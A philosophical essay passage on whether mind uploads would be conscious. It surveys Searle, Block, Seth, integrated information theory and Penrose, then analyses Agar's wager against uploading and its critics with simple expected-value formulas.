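Someone who rejects functionalism can accept that an upload would remember, joke and grieve as the person did, and still deny that it would feel anything. In *Replication Ethics* (2019), the physicist Adrian Kent points out that no firm facts about consciousness rule this out. One can easily imagine theories in which experience depends on what a system is made of as well as how it is organised.

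People reach this conclusion for different reasons. Some think only living matter can have experiences. Supporters of integrated information theory think hardware needs the right physical connections to be conscious, whether or not it is alive. The physicist Roger Penrose and the anaesthetist Stuart Hameroff think the brain does something no computer can calculate. These reasons lead to different answers about whether a better kind of chip could make a copy conscious.

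### The Chinese Room and the nation of China

In 1980 Searle imagined himself locked in a room with a rulebook in English. People outside pass in questions written in Chinese. He knows no Chinese, but he uses the rulebook to choose which symbols to send back, and his answers are so good that the people outside take him for a native speaker. He still doesn't understand a word. Searle argued that a computer running a Chinese-speaking program is in the same position, since it also only matches symbols by their shape. He concluded that running a program can't be enough for understanding, or for having a mind.

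The usual reply is that the whole room understands Chinese, even though Searle, who is only one part of it, doesn't. No single neuron in a Chinese speaker's brain understands Chinese either. Searle answered that he could memorise the rulebook and do all the work in his head, and that he still wouldn't understand Chinese even though the whole system was inside him. A functionalist can say that his head would then contain two minds, and that the English-speaking one has no access to the Chinese-speaking one. This sounds strange, but so does the premise that a man could memorise such a large program.

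A rulebook for conversation is more like a chatbot than an upload, but Searle also considered a program that simulates a Chinese speaker's brain synapse by synapse. Here the man operates an enormous set of water pipes with one valve for each synapse. The book tells him which valves to turn, and eventually the right answer comes out. Searle thought it obvious that neither the man nor the pipes understand Chinese. He argued that the simulation copies the pattern of signals but not the brain's power to produce a mind, just as a perfect computer model of a stomach can't digest a pizza.

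Searle called his position biological naturalism. He thought that something other than neurons could produce experience only if it had causal powers equal to theirs, and that no machine gets such powers merely by running a program. He never specified what these powers are, so an engineer wouldn't know how to build them into a machine.

In 1978, Block used the case of the nation of China to argue against functionalism in general. In this case, everyone in China receives a two-way radio and does the job of a neuron. Satellites display the overall state of the system to everyone, and the population controls an artificial body by radio. The nation has inputs, outputs and internal states that affect one another as those of a brain do. Block found it very hard to believe that the nation would feel anything when someone pinched the body, and if it wouldn't, functionalism is false.

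This intuition is doubtful evidence. Each person in China would have to do the work of about 60 neurons. If a radio call took one second where a synapse takes about a millisecond, the country would need 17 minutes to simulate one second of brain activity. People who imagine the case probably picture a crowd with handsets, which unsurprisingly doesn't seem to feel pain. The people in the crowd also have minds of their own, which makes a further mind seem superfluous. An upload wouldn't involve a crowd or components with minds. Dennett and Chalmers both accepted that the nation would have a mind.

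### What the brain's chemistry might add

Block has since made a more specific proposal in a 2025 paper, *Can Only Meat Machines Be Conscious?*, and he also discussed the paper's question with the physicist Sean Carroll on the podcast Mindscape. The paper distinguishes a role from its realizer. Fragility, for example, is a role that a thing has if it breaks when someone hits it, and the realizer is whatever makes it break. A teacup and a dry biscuit are both fragile, but for different molecular reasons.

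A neuron's role might be to fire when its inputs reach a threshold. *Exorcising the Ghost in the Machine* gives electrochemical processing as Block's example of a realizer, the physical process that performs a role. In a neuron, that means charged atoms crossing a membrane and chemical messengers crossing the gaps between cells. An emulation preserves the role by calculating where the charged atoms would go, but no atoms cross a membrane. If experience depends on that movement, adding detail to the emulation won't make it conscious.

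Block presents this as a possibility that most theories of consciousness neglect. He also notes that a clever computer is a better candidate for consciousness than a simple animal if roles matter most, but a worse one if realizers do.

According to the blog post *Does consciousness require biology?*, Block admits that the realizers may themselves be doing computations. A channel in a cell membrane, for example, opens when the voltage passes a certain value, and that is also a role. Block replies that a low enough level won't be computational. He is probably right, but a functionalist can ask why experience should depend on that level, when a substitute with the same effects wouldn't change what the person says or does. The gradual replacement argument was meant to make this question hard to answer, though Block thinks it assumes its conclusion.

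Perhaps role and realizer can't be separated in this way. In a keynote abstract (ESPP 2026), the speaker argues that biological naturalism is better understood as the claim that the two are inextricably related in living, conscious beings. The neuroscientist Anil Seth has made the most detailed case for a similar view.

### Whether consciousness depends on being alive

In *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism*, Seth defends the view that only living systems are conscious, though perhaps not all of them. He doesn't think life has to be based on carbon. He ties consciousness to the way an organism keeps itself going. Besides passing on signals, neurons repair themselves and regenerate the conditions for their own existence, and the brain as a whole monitors and regulates a body that will die if this regulation fails. A simulation can represent all this, but a model of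 metabolism doesn't turn food into tissue. Seth counts metabolism, like digestion, among the functions that necessarily involve particular materials.

Seth rejects the functionalist view that metabolism only keeps the brain running, as a power supply does for a computer. He denies that the brain's metabolism can be neatly separated from its computation. According to a 2023 study, some of the electrical spikes that neurons fire protect them from a build-up of damaging oxygen compounds. If so, some of the spikes that supposedly carry out the brain's computation also help maintain its cells.

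He also draws on an idea from the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton, who calls ordinary software "immortal" because it can outlive the machine it runs on and give the same result on another. This requires constantly correcting errors, such as a 1 turning into a 0, which takes energy. Brains use remarkably little energy, so whatever they compute is probably "mortal", meaning that it can't be separated from the tissue that computes it. If so, the brain has no separate program that an uploader could copy.

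Something similar happened in electronics when the researcher Adrian Thompson used an evolutionary algorithm to configure reprogrammable chips. Some of the resulting designs depended on where components lay in relation to the chip's power supply, and others depended on the temperature of the room. Thompson tried to fix the dependence on temperature by optimising his chips in fridges set to different temperatures. A copy of only the official circuit diagram would have left out part of what made the chips work.

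But this example can also support functionalists. Once an engineer knows that temperature matters, they can add it to the model. Thompson's chips show that a copy may need much more detail than anyone expected, but not that a sufficiently detailed copy would lack anything. Chalmers already requires a functional duplicate to include whatever affects the system's behaviour. If the brain's computation is mortal, an emulation would have to simulate the tissue instead of extracting a program. Seth is right that such a simulation might not be exact, but that doesn't settle whether small errors matter.

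Seth suggests a way to investigate how much detail is necessary. Engineers can build bridges without knowing about quantum mechanics because it wouldn't improve their predictions of how a bridge will behave. New statistical measures can test whether brains are similar, for example whether knowing about the molecules improves predictions based on the behaviour of groups of neurons. Computers pass such a test by design, but evolved brains may not. If brains fail, it would be much harder to upload people cheaply, though a sufficiently fine-grained emulation could still include the necessary detail.

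The central question is therefore why life should matter for experience in particular. *Can artificial systems become conscious?* gives the basic functionalist reply that a physical difference between a simulated process and a biological one doesn't by itself show that biology is necessary. General anaesthesia gives functionalists some further support. The patient's neurons go on metabolising and repairing themselves, but they affect one another differently, and experience stops. Being alive is clearly not enough for experience, but it could still be necessary, as oxygen is for a fire. Experiments on living people can't test whether it is, because the subjects stay alive throughout.

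Seth says that his arguments make functionalism less plausible but do not disprove it. In *The illusion of conscious AI*, he allows that "neuromorphic" hardware, which works more like a brain, could change the odds. *Peirce's revenge on the Chinese Room* places him between the two camps because he is willing to consider several materials, but not all of them.

### Cells that manufacture themselves

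The biologist Johannes Jaeger is less cautious. In a talk at the Medical University of Vienna in February 2026, he put the chance that uploading will ever make anyone immortal at basically zero. In *The Cyborg Myth*, he argues that advocates of uploading commit an "abstraction fallacy". In his view, they describe the brain as a pattern of signals, which is a useful simplification, but then mistake the pattern for the mind itself and assume they can move it somewhere else.

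Jaeger thinks they leave out self-manufacture. A cell's enzymes help to link amino acids into chains, which fold into working proteins only if the acidity and the concentrations of various chemicals inside the cell are right. Some of these proteins sit in the cell's membrane and keep those conditions right by pumping substances in and out. Others are the enzymes that help to link the amino acids. The cell needs food from outside, but it makes all of its own working parts.

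A computer isn't like this, because engineers built the hardware and a program can't rebuild the chip it runs on. A program could run the factory that makes its chips, but something would have to make the factory, and so on. A simulated cell's membrane does nothing to hold the computer together. Jaeger concludes that the simulation lacks the kind of organisation that minds depend on.

He adds that no simulation of a cell can be complete. He argues that because the processes in the loop depend on one another for their existence, nobody can list in advance all the states a cell could enter. Jaeger says that the theoretical biologist Robert Rosen proved this mathematically, though he also calls it "Rosen's conjecture" and admits that it is controversial. As Jaeger reads him, Rosen allows that people can simulate a cell's behaviour and denies only that they can capture every possible future.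 This is a much weaker objection to uploading than it sounds, because an upload could respond as the person might have responded without a list of everything the person's cells might ever have done.

Jaeger also attacks the gradual replacement argument, partly by claiming that it assumes neurons affect one another only through spikes. Chalmers doesn't assume this. The more serious worry, which seems fair, is that nobody could be certain of having found everything a neuron does. But even if Jaeger is right about how cells work, he hasn't shown that self-manufacture has anything to do with experience. Bacteria manufacture themselves too, and few people think bacteria have experiences. Jaeger insists that whether present computer designs can support sentience is not an open empirical question, but he also says, more accurately, that biological naturalism needs more empirical support.

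### Whether computation needs an observer

The following month, Alexander Lerchner used the same name for a different argument in *The Abstraction Fallacy* (2026), a paper that Google DeepMind lists. He claims that computation isn't a physical process in its own right. The voltages in a chip vary continuously, and someone has to decide which count as 1 and which as 0. He thinks only a being with experiences can do this, so computation presupposes experience and can't create it.

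Worden (2025), in *Computers, meaning, and consciousness*, reasons similarly that the key to decoding a computer's states lies outside the computer, just as a book doesn't contain the knowledge a reader needs to understand it. Bishop, in *Artificial Intelligence Is Stupid and Causal Reasoning Will Not Fix It*, tries to show that the functionalist view leads to absurdity. If the right computation were enough for sensation, he argues, sensation would be everywhere, because one can read a computation into almost any physical process. In an example that Seth repeats, the water in a bucket might briefly match the organisation of a brain if someone divided it up in a contrived enough way.

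The functionalist can answer that the meaning of a chip's states may depend on an observer, but their effects don't. If everyone agreed tomorrow to call the high voltages 0 and the low ones 1, every upload would carry on as before. The bucket isn't a problem either, because Chalmers requires the parts of a system to respond correctly in any situation, not just to pass through the right states once by luck. *The Projective Consciousness Model and Phenomenal Selfhood* also holds that brains and computers carry out definite computations, whatever anyone thinks about them.

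This seems a good answer to the charge that computation exists only in an observer's interpretation. But it doesn't show that the physical causes inside a computer resemble those inside a brain. Lerchner says that an artificial system could be conscious, but only if its physical constitution made it so. Integrated information theory is an attempt to specify exactly what kind of constitution that would be.

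### Integrated information theory

The neuroscientist Giulio Tononi starts from features he thinks every experience has, such as unity, and asks what a physical system would need to account for them. To account for unity, he argues, the system's parts must affect one another so thoroughly that it can't be divided without losing something. His integrated information theory measures this with a quantity called Φ (phi).

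In a simplified example, two lamps, A and B, are wired so that at every tick of a clock each takes on the state the other had one tick earlier. If A is now on and B is off, then A was off and B was on one tick earlier. The present state of the pair identifies one of four possible past states, which is two bits of information. If the wires are cut and each lamp is fed a random signal instead, neither lamp's state gives any information about its own past. The connected pair therefore had two bits of information about its past that the separate lamps lack.

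If A controls B but B has no effect on A, however, the pair counts as having no integration, because removing any influence of B on A changes nothing. *Is artificial consciousness achievable?* (2024) states the general rule that only systems with feedback loops can integrate information.

To find the Φ of a larger system, one considers every way of dividing it and takes the loss from the division that loses least. Among overlapping groups of parts, the theory counts the one with the highest Φ as conscious. *Ascribing Consciousness to Artificial Intelligence* (2015) explains that such a group is called a "complex", and that the brain may also contain minor complexes with a minimal consciousness of their own.

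*Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?* (2025) emphasises that the whole set of causes and effects counts, including those of parts that are inactive at the time. A neuron that stays silent when it could have fired contributes to the experience. Disabling it could change the experience even if every other neuron behaved exactly as before.

Searle objected that information exists only for an observer, while consciousness doesn't depend on one. According to *Consciousness and Automated Reasoning* (2020), Tononi and his collaborator Christof Koch replied that by information they mean the differences a system makes to itself. This also sets Tononi's theory apart from functionalism, because two systems can produce the same outputs through the same steps and still have different internal physical causes.

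### A network and the computer that simulates it

*Dissociating Artificial Intelligence from Artificial Consciousness* (Findlay, Marshall and colleagues, 2024), whose co-authors include Tononi and Koch, examines this difference using pairs of systems built from simple on/off units. In each pair, one system is a basic stored-program computer, which keeps its instructions in memory as data, and it simulates the other with full functional equivalence.

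A stored-program computer simulating the two lamps would keep the state of each lamp in a memory cell. In every cycle it would fetch the two values, find the matching line in its stored rules, and write the new values back. Nothing in the hardware corresponds to the wires between the lamps. The two memory cells affect each other only through a shared circuit, which would treat the contents of any other program in the same way.

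A functionalist who cares only about the sequence of states must treat the lamps and the computer alike. They are very different under integrated information theory, because the lamps form one whole and a computer probably doesn't. *What we are is more than what we do* (2021) says that a computer would likely break down into many parts without any meaningful causal structure, whatever software it runs.

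Findlay and colleagues conclude that two systems can be functionally equivalent without having equivalent experiences, and that this doesn't depend on which function the computer simulates. A programmer can load the rules of a completely different network without changing the computer's physical structure. They infer that a digital computer could simulate a person's behaviour, possibly even by simulating the person's neurons, without having the person's experience.

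Nobody can calculate Φ for anything like a brain, so the inference from small networks to brains has to rest on general reasoning. Even the nervous system of the roundworm *C. elegans*, with 302 neurons, can be split in two in about 4 × 10⁹⁰ ways, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. The reasoning seems sound, since running a larger program doesn't rewire the chip. The theory itself is much more doubtful. In 2014 the computer scientist Scott Aaronson pointed out that a large enough grid of simple logic gates would have a higher Φ than a human brain while doing nothing intelligent. Tononi accepted that such a grid would be conscious. Most people would sooner give up the theory, though anyone who accepts that the nation of China could have a mind is in a weak position to reject a theory for its strange conclusions.

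### The same emulation on different hardware

In Tononi's theory, consciousness doesn't require living tissue. *What we are is more than what we do* says that a silicon brain whose causal structure was very similar to a natural one would be conscious in the same sense as we are. *Is artificial consciousness achievable?* draws the same conclusion for a neuromorphic computer with neuron-like elements. Whether an upload is conscious would therefore depend on the machine running it. Two machines might run the same emulation and produce the same conversation, with consciousness present in only one of them.

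Suppose a company runs an upload on brain-like chips, then moves it overnight to an ordinary data centre to save money. In the morning the upload says it slept well. If integrated information theory is true, the upload is no longer conscious, although some of the data centre's circuits may have minimal consciousness. Moving the upload back to the brain-like chips would make it conscious again, and it would not remember a gap.

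The theory requires physically separate parts that affect one another as the neurons did, so a chip wouldn't qualify just because its manufacturer called it neuromorphic. Seth notes that some neuromorphic chips merely use spikes to communicate, while others use analogue circuits whose function depends more directly on the material. A chip that sent spikes but used one shared circuit to calculate the activity of thousands of neurons in turn would have much the same problem as an ordinary computer.

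Gradual replacement is a problem for this view, and *Ascribing Consciousness to Artificial Intelligence* uses it to criticise Tononi's theory. On that theory, experience can continue if surgeons replace neurons with devices that have the same physical causes and effects. But if the devices send their work by radio to a computer outside the skull, more and more of the brain's causal structure disappears. Experience should then change or vanish while the patient keeps describing it as normal, as Chalmers's Joe does. Tononi's supporters have to accept that someone could be as wrong as Joe, but they can at least explain the error, because on their theory the radio version breaks up the causal structure that experience depends on.

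### Processes that no computer can calculate

Searle and Tononi are willing to grant that a computer could do all the brain's work. Penrose denies it, as Jaeger does, but he argues from mathematics and not from biology. His argument, from *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989), uses Kurt Gödel's theorem about formal systems, which are sets of axioms and rules for proving mathematical statements. Gödel showed that for any consistent system F that includes basic arithmetic, there is a statement G that is true but that F can't prove. Penrose argues as follows:

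1. Suppose that F captures everything human mathematicians can establish.
2. Mathematicians can see that G is true.
3. F can't prove G, so F doesn't capture everything they can establish.

Since this works for any F, he concludes that no set of rules captures human understanding, and therefore that the brain doesn't just carry out a computation.

Most logicians and philosophers reject step 2. G is true only if F is consistent, meaning that F never contradicts itself, so mathematicians can't see that G is true unless they can see that F is consistent. If F were a complete description of how mathematicians' brains work, it would be far too long for anyone to check. People also make mistakes, so F might not be consistent. A computer can prove that *if* F is consistent then G is true, and it isn't clear that humans can do any better.

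Penrose needs a physical process that no computer can reproduce, and since known physics doesn't seem to offer one, he looks to unknown physics. In quantum mechanics, a particle can be in a combination of two places until something makes it settle in one. Penrose proposes that gravity causes this after a time of roughly ħ/E, where ħ is the reduced Planck constant and E measures the gravitational difference between the two arrangements, so the particle settles sooner when the difference is larger. He suggests that the outcome is neither random nor computable, and that moments of experience occur when it happens. Hameroff proposed that this takes place in microtubules, tiny protein tubes that form part of the skeleton of every neuron.

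The brain is warm and wet, which normally destroys delicate quantum states almost at once. In 2000 the physicist Max Tegmark calculated that they would last between 10⁻²⁰ and 10⁻¹³ seconds in the brain, while neurons take around a thousandth of a second to fire. Hameroff and his colleagues replied that Tegmark had modelled the wrong arrangement and that microtubules could protect such states for much longer. In 2020 physicists under the Gran Sasso mountain in Italy reported that they had found no sign of the faint radiation predicted by the simplest version of the theory that gravity collapses quantum states. Their result doesn't rule out other versions.

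Supporters point to experiments with anaesthetics. In a 2024 study, rats given a drug that stabilises microtubules took about a minute longer to pass out under an anaesthetic gas. This suggests that microtubules may be involved in how the gas works. But microtubules also transport materials inside neurons and help maintain their shape, so explaining the result doesn't require quantum effects. No one has shown that microtubules in a living brain carry out quantum computations, let alone that these produce experience.

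Even that discovery wouldn't be enough for Penrose, because an ordinary computer can calculate anything a quantum computer can, although it may take impractically long. Uploading would be far harder, but still possible in principle. For Penrose to be right, the new physics must be both true and non-computable, and the only evidence that it is non-computable is the argument from Gödel.

Seth's more modest point, about computability, is that a digital computer can only approximate continuous processes. Small errors grow in a chaotic system, so an emulation would soon diverge from what the original brain would have done. But the original brain is noisy too, and a slightly different temperature would also have changed what it did. If the errors are smaller than this ordinary noise, it is hard to see why they would take away anyone's experience.

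Knight (2019), in *Refuting Strong AI*, argues from relativity instead. If running a program produced consciousness, an engineer could reset the program to an earlier conscious state and give it different input, so that one state led to two streams of experience. Knight thinks this is impossible because physically identical copies must be the same conscious subject, and a subject can't experience two diverging streams in places that no signal can connect. Someone who agrees with Parfit about divided brains will reply that there are two subjects once the copies diverge, each with a single stream, and that this is consistent with relativity.

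Searle and Tononi allow for an upload that reproduces a person's behavior perfectly and feels nothing. If Penrose is right, a digital upload should also be worse than the original person at something, because it lacks the process that gives people their understanding. The defect might be hard to notice outside mathematics.

The table compares what these views imply. "Brain-like chips" are chips whose separate physical parts affect one another as the neurons did.

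| View | Upload on an ordinary digital computer | Upload on brain-like chips | Gradually replaced brain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consciousness needs living matter | Not conscious | Probably not conscious, though Seth thinks the chances improve as hardware becomes more like a brain or a living thing | Experience changes or ends along the way, if the surgery is possible at all |
| Consciousness needs the right physical causal structure (integrated information theory) | Not conscious as a whole; at most, isolated parts have minimal consciousness | Conscious, if the chips reproduce the brain's causal structure closely enough | Conscious if the replacements preserve that structure; not if an ordinary computer takes over the work |
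| Consciousness needs a non-computable process (Penrose and Hameroff) | Not conscious, and unable to do everything the person could | Not conscious, unless the chips also carry out the non-computable process | Loses experience and some abilities, unless the replacements carry out that process |

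## The view that uploading is too risky for any individual

In *Ray Kurzweil and Uploading*, the philosopher Nicholas Agar (2011) argues that even people who find the case for conscious uploads convincing are rational to refuse to stake their lives on it. He leaves open whether uploads would be conscious, but thinks any real doubt makes destructive uploading a bad bet. He calls the argument Searle's wager because he takes his doubt from Searle's Chinese Room, though any other reason for thinking that a digital copy feels nothing would work as well.

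Agar argues against the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who expects people to replace more and more of their brains with faster electronics until the neurons hardly matter. Agar accepts the early steps, and thinks people will want electronic replacements for peripheral parts of the brain, such as those that process vision. But he thinks they should stop before electronics become the main carrier of their thoughts. He counts crossing that line as uploading, whether it happens in one operation or at some point in a long series of small ones.

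### The four outcomes

A person offered uploading can accept or refuse, and either Kurzweil or Searle is right. Agar sets out the four outcomes in a table.

| | Kurzweil is right: the upload is conscious and is the same person | Searle is right: the upload is not conscious |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the biological brain | A. The person lives, with any enhancements a biological brain can take, and misses the bigger ones | B. The person lives, with the same enhancements, and escapes death |
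| Upload and destroy the brain | C. The person lives longer, free of disease and with a far greater intellect | D. The person is dead, and a machine without experience has taken over |

Agar models his argument on Pascal's wager. The mathematician Blaise Pascal argued that people should try to believe in God even if they think God very unlikely to exist, because an eternity in heaven is infinitely good and so outweighs any finite loss. Agar doesn't endorse Pascal's argument. The gains and losses in his own table are all finite, so he can't ignore the probabilities as Pascal did, and his argument works only if Searle's view has a fair chance of being true.

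Agar suspects that most philosophers of mind would reject Searle's argument, but he points out that they reach their conclusions by weighing reasons on both sides, and that intelligent people weigh them differently. Someone who is 80 percent sure that computers can be conscious might defend that view vigorously in a debate, but they would still have to allow a 20 percent chance that uploading would kill them. Agar contends that 20 percent, or even less, is enough to make uploading irrational.

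That doesn't follow from the table alone, since people accept some risk of death for a large enough benefit. Agar supports it with two further claims.

Agar's first claim is that people who are offered uploading will have a great deal to lose. He draws on the gerontologist Aubrey de Grey, who predicts that medicine will eventually add years to people's lives faster than they use them up. De Grey calls this point longevity escape velocity, and expects people who reach it to live for about a thousand years. Agar's argument doesn't require this to happen soon, only before uploading, which he considers harder because it requires a complete understanding of the brain and a way of turning all of it into computation. If he is right about the order, the people deciding whether to upload will be healthy and won't be ageing.

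His second claim is that they will have surprisingly little to gain. A one-in-ten chance of $1 million and a one-in-a-thousand chance of $100 million are both worth $100,000 on average, but most people would prefer the first, because $1 million would already buy most of what they want. Agar thinks enhancement is similar, because people with improved biological brains will already be able to live very long lives, learn languages easily and play better bridge. Kurzweil promises uploads a mind that eventually spreads through the universe, but Agar thinks few people have desires that only such a mind could satisfy.

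### When uploading pays

The argument is easier to assess as a formula. Let continued biological life be worth 1 to the person deciding, whichever theory is true. Let a failed upload be worth 0, and a successful one k. If p is the probability of success, uploading is worth p × k on average, and it pays only if

p × k > 1.

At p = 0.8, k must exceed 1.25, so life after a successful upload must be more than 25 percent better than the life the person would otherwise have had. At p = 0.5 it must be more than twice as good, and at p = 0.99 only about 1 percent better.

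The philosopher John Danaher, in *Should we Upload Our Minds?* (2011), pointed out that Agar supplies no figures. He found that Agar's two claims supported the conclusion for some values but couldn't prove that they always did. The formula shows that they don't. Suppose, as Agar holds, that death is far worse than living and a successful upload is only slightly better than biological life, say 10 percent. Someone who is 95 percent confident that uploading will succeed should still upload, because 0.95 × 1.1 is slightly more than 1. Agar's conclusion therefore follows only if the gain is small compared with the doubt about success.

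Danaher also thought that the lottery example brought in an aversion to risk that the usual rule of maximising the average payoff leaves out. But the rule can account for this aversion through a lower k, if a person benefits less from each further enhancement. Anyone who has lowered k for this reason can't then cite the lottery as a separate reason for caution.

Agar's table has only two columns and leaves out the possibility that the upload is conscious but is somebody else. An optimist who gives consciousness an 80 percent chance, and survival a 70 percent chance if the upload is conscious, should put p, the probability of surviving as a conscious upload, at 0.56. Uploading would then have to be almost 1.8 times as good as staying biological to be worth the risk. This strengthens Agar's argument, as would any chance that the technicians make a mistake.

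The calculation is different for someone who is dying. If their remaining biological life is worth b instead of 1, uploading has the higher expected value when p × k > b. A patient with one year left, who could gain fifty years of similar quality, should accept if p is above 2 percent. Danaher compares this with cryonics, where a company freezes a terminally ill customer who has nothing to lose by trying. Agar concedes that uploading could be rational for people with untreatable diseases if it becomes available before medicine can save them.

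The concession matters because the wager gives healthy people only a reason to delay uploading. They could live out their biological lives and upload at the end, when b is close to zero. As long as people still age, then, Agar's reasoning supports uploading late rather than never. A person who had stopped ageing might never get the chance to upload at the end of life, since most of the remaining dangers would be accidents, and some of those destroy the brain.

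Agar's argument depends heavily on treatments that stop ageing arriving before uploading does. Michael Hauskeller, in a review quoted on a discussion page also called *Ray Kurzweil and Uploading*, found Agar's confidence about life extension "curiously techno-optimistic". Danaher raises a better objection in *Is mind-uploading existentially risky?* (2014). Someone who is offered an upload may not have access to those treatments, and it won't help them that people in 2011 expected the treatments to come first. Agar could advise them to take whatever treatment there is and hope for a better one before they die, but a few extra months might well be worth less than the chance of a successful upload.

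### How much doubt is reasonable

In *Searle's Wager* (2011), Neil Levy criticised the version of the argument in Agar's book *Humanity's End*, where Agar wrote that the wager requires only a nonzero probability that Searle is right. Levy replied that a rule against any act that might cause death can't guide anybody, because almost every act might cause death.

Danaher's account of the debate, published by the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, gives some of Levy's examples of other things that can kill, including crossing the road and the brain implants that Agar recommends. In recommending implants, Agar assumes that the brain consists of fairly separate modules. If that is wrong, replacing one of them might end consciousness altogether. Levy concludes only that Agar hasn't shown uploading to be a bad idea.

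Levy is right about the rule, but Agar's argument does not need it. If the chance of dying while crossing the road is one in a million, reaching the other side has to improve a person's life by only about a millionth to be worth the risk. Uploading at p = 0.8 has to improve it by a quarter. In his 2011 paper, Agar repeats the remark about zero but later accepts that a tiny probability would not be enough. He gives up the rule in his reply to Levy, *On the irrationality of mind-uploading* (2012). Danaher reports that Agar now says the risk must be high enough to take seriously, and that the risk from uploading is high enough.

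Implants are a harder case for Agar. Anyone who gives Searle's view a 20 percent chance of being right should also think there is some chance that a patient with an electronic visual system would describe what is outside the window while seeing nothing. That would be a serious loss, though less serious than death. Agar expects people to accept such implants to perform better, so he needs to explain why the same doubt should count for so much less there.

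Levy's other main objection is that the probability of death is lower than Agar thinks. Agar answers with a principle of epistemic modesty. If people disagree with you about a matter of fact, have as good access to it as you do, and don't seem to have an ulterior motive, you should take seriously the possibility that they are right. By this principle, Searle's critics should take seriously his denial that computers think, since he has the same arguments in front of him as they do and no apparent ulterior motive.

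Agar adds that experiments can't settle whether uploads are conscious. At best, a person could confirm it by becoming an upload, which means taking the risk in question. Confidence that computers can be conscious also depends partly on other disputed views. Agar believes that everything in the world is physical, but he admits that he could be wrong, and that computer consciousness would be less likely if he were. Danaher accepts most of this but warns against taking the reasoning too far, because almost any claim looks improbable once someone has listed enough uncertain things it might depend on.

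Agar also asks readers to imagine that an all-knowing being offers them a bet on their main philosophical beliefs. They win a small sum of money if the beliefs are true and die if they are false. Agar is fairly sure of his own beliefs but would still refuse. Danaher objects that this restates the wager and gives no new reason to accept it. One could also object that the prize is so small that k is barely above 1, and anyone with the slightest doubt should refuse. The example shows that people aren't certain of their philosophical beliefs, which few would deny, but it can't show what they should do when the prize is large.

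Modesty is therefore a reason to keep p below 1, but it doesn't determine how far below. A functionalist who has considered Searle's argument carefully and thinks it contains a plain mistake could reasonably set p at 95 percent, and a more cautious one at 60 percent. Very high figures are hard to defend because the philosophers who know the arguments best remain divided. But at any of these figures, a large enough k would still make uploading worthwhile, so the main question is how much a person would gain from a successful upload.

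### How large the gain could be

According to Danaher's summary at the IEET, Levy accused Agar of judging the risks of uploading as people of the future would, with long and healthy lives to protect, but judging the benefits as people do now. Most people would take a certain £1 million over a 1 percent chance of £150 million. Someone who already has many millions might take the gamble, because another million would change little for them. People who have been healthy and clever for centuries may likewise feel that more biological life would add little.

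Agar had considered a similar example, with Donald Trump as the rich man, and answered that we can't adopt the point of view of beings more intelligent than we are before we become like them. This answer seems weak, because the people who will face the choice in his scenario are not like us. He has already given them extra centuries of life and better brains to make their deaths a greater loss.

Agar's second defence is that k might even be less than 1. Many of the things people care about may depend on their having roughly human minds. He suspects that parents would be as horrified to learn that they will soon stop caring about their children as to learn that they will soon be unable to protect them. In his reply to Levy, he adds that a mind on Kurzweil's scale might have little individuality left. If k were below 1, uploading would be a mistake even for someone certain that uploads are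 conscious. But the argument would then no longer be a wager, because it wouldn't depend on the chance that Searle is right.

Danaher replies that an upload needn't become so alien. It could run at a human level, though he then wonders what it would offer that an endless biological life wouldn't. One answer is safety from accidents. In *Prudential Longtermism*, Gustafsson and Kosonen estimate that people who stopped ageing but kept the yearly risk of death of a 30-year-old American, 0.13 percent, would have a life expectancy of about 770 years. They would have a 27 percent chance of reaching 1,000 and practically no chance of reaching 10,000. Even a human-level upload could last much longer if it had spare copies in several places.

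If the formula counts every year equally, a million years as an upload would be worth about 1,300 times as much as 770 years in a body. Uploading would then be the better choice if the probability that the upload would be conscious were above 0.08 percent, so even someone who was almost sure that Searle was right should choose to upload.

But the years may not count equally. On one view that Gustafsson and Kosonen examine, people have reason to care about a future self in proportion to their psychological connection with it, which weakens as memories fade. If a fraction w of the connection survives each year, an upload that never dies is worth only w/(1 − w) years to the person deciding now, or 99 years if w is 99 percent. With the same discount, the life of an unageing biological person is worth about 88 years once the risk of accidents is included. That makes k only about 1.13, so at p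 = 0.8 Agar's argument against uploading succeeds. The wager therefore depends partly on how much people should care about a distant self who has forgotten them.

Gustafsson and Kosonen say k could also become very large if many copies of a person ran at once. They reject the idea that a person with several future copies should care only about the average copy. Suppose one copy will live happily for four years. Adding a second that lives happily for one year can't make things worse for the original person. Having both live for three years would be better than that, since one copy gains two years and the other loses only one. So two lives of three years are better for the person than one of four, although the average is lower. If this is right, the benefits of uploading grow with the number of copies. But most people don't see a hundred copies of themselves as a hundred times as good as one,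 and someone who doesn't care about extra copies can leave them out of k.

Raising k might also lower p. The main benefit Kurzweil sees in uploading is speed, since electronic signals travel millions of times faster than signals in the brain. Agar notes that the brain does its fastest work, such as keeping the body upright or working out where a tennis ball will land, without any awareness. He wonders whether thinking could become too fast to be conscious. This is only speculation, and slowing the upload down would remove the danger, but it would also remove much of what Kurzweil thinks makes uploading worthwhile.

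The value of zero for a failed upload is less controversial. Gustafsson and Kosonen, who are far more hopeful about uploading than Agar, agree that an unconscious simulation would be worth nothing to the person if well-being consists in pleasant experience. Levy appealed to a modified biological view of personal identity to argue that the end of consciousness need not mean death. This puzzled Agar and Danaher, because destructive uploading doesn't leave an organism. Some people might give a failed upload a little value for finishing the person's novel or raising their children. If they set that value at 0.2, the gain needed at p = 0.8 falls only from 1.25 to 1.2.

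Agar advises caution for now about research that leads towards uploading. Levy thinks investing in this research could still be reasonable, just as a man of fifty who doesn't enjoy bridge might learn it because he expects to enjoy it when he retires. Agar replies that the man can picture his retirement and knows that he will be the one playing, whereas someone who plans to become an upload can't picture life as an upload or know that they will be the one living it.

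### Making a copy and keeping the original

Nondestructive uploading seems to avoid the wager, since the original person is no worse off if the copy feels nothing. Agar still opposes it because he doubts that uploads and biological people could live together on fair terms for long. He expects uploads to become more powerful at an accelerating rate, while biological people improve slowly or not at all.

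The political theorist Francis Fukuyama worries that liberal democracy depends on citizens being roughly equal in their abilities. The transhumanist James Hughes thinks a society could protect everyone's rights as persons however much their abilities differed. Agar grants that this might work if the gap were moderate and steady, but doesn't think it would if the gap kept growing. Whether the uploads are conscious doesn't matter here, because a machine that merely acts as if it were superintelligent could push people aside just as effectively.

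This may be a good reason for a society to restrict copying, but it isn't a reason for any one person to refuse. One more upload hardly changes the balance of power, and whoever makes it gets all the benefit while everyone shares the danger. Agar shows at most that people would be wise to agree on a limit.

### When a whole population places the same bet

Agar's formula applies to one person, and its result doesn't depend on how many others upload. For a population, though, the source of the risk matters a great deal.

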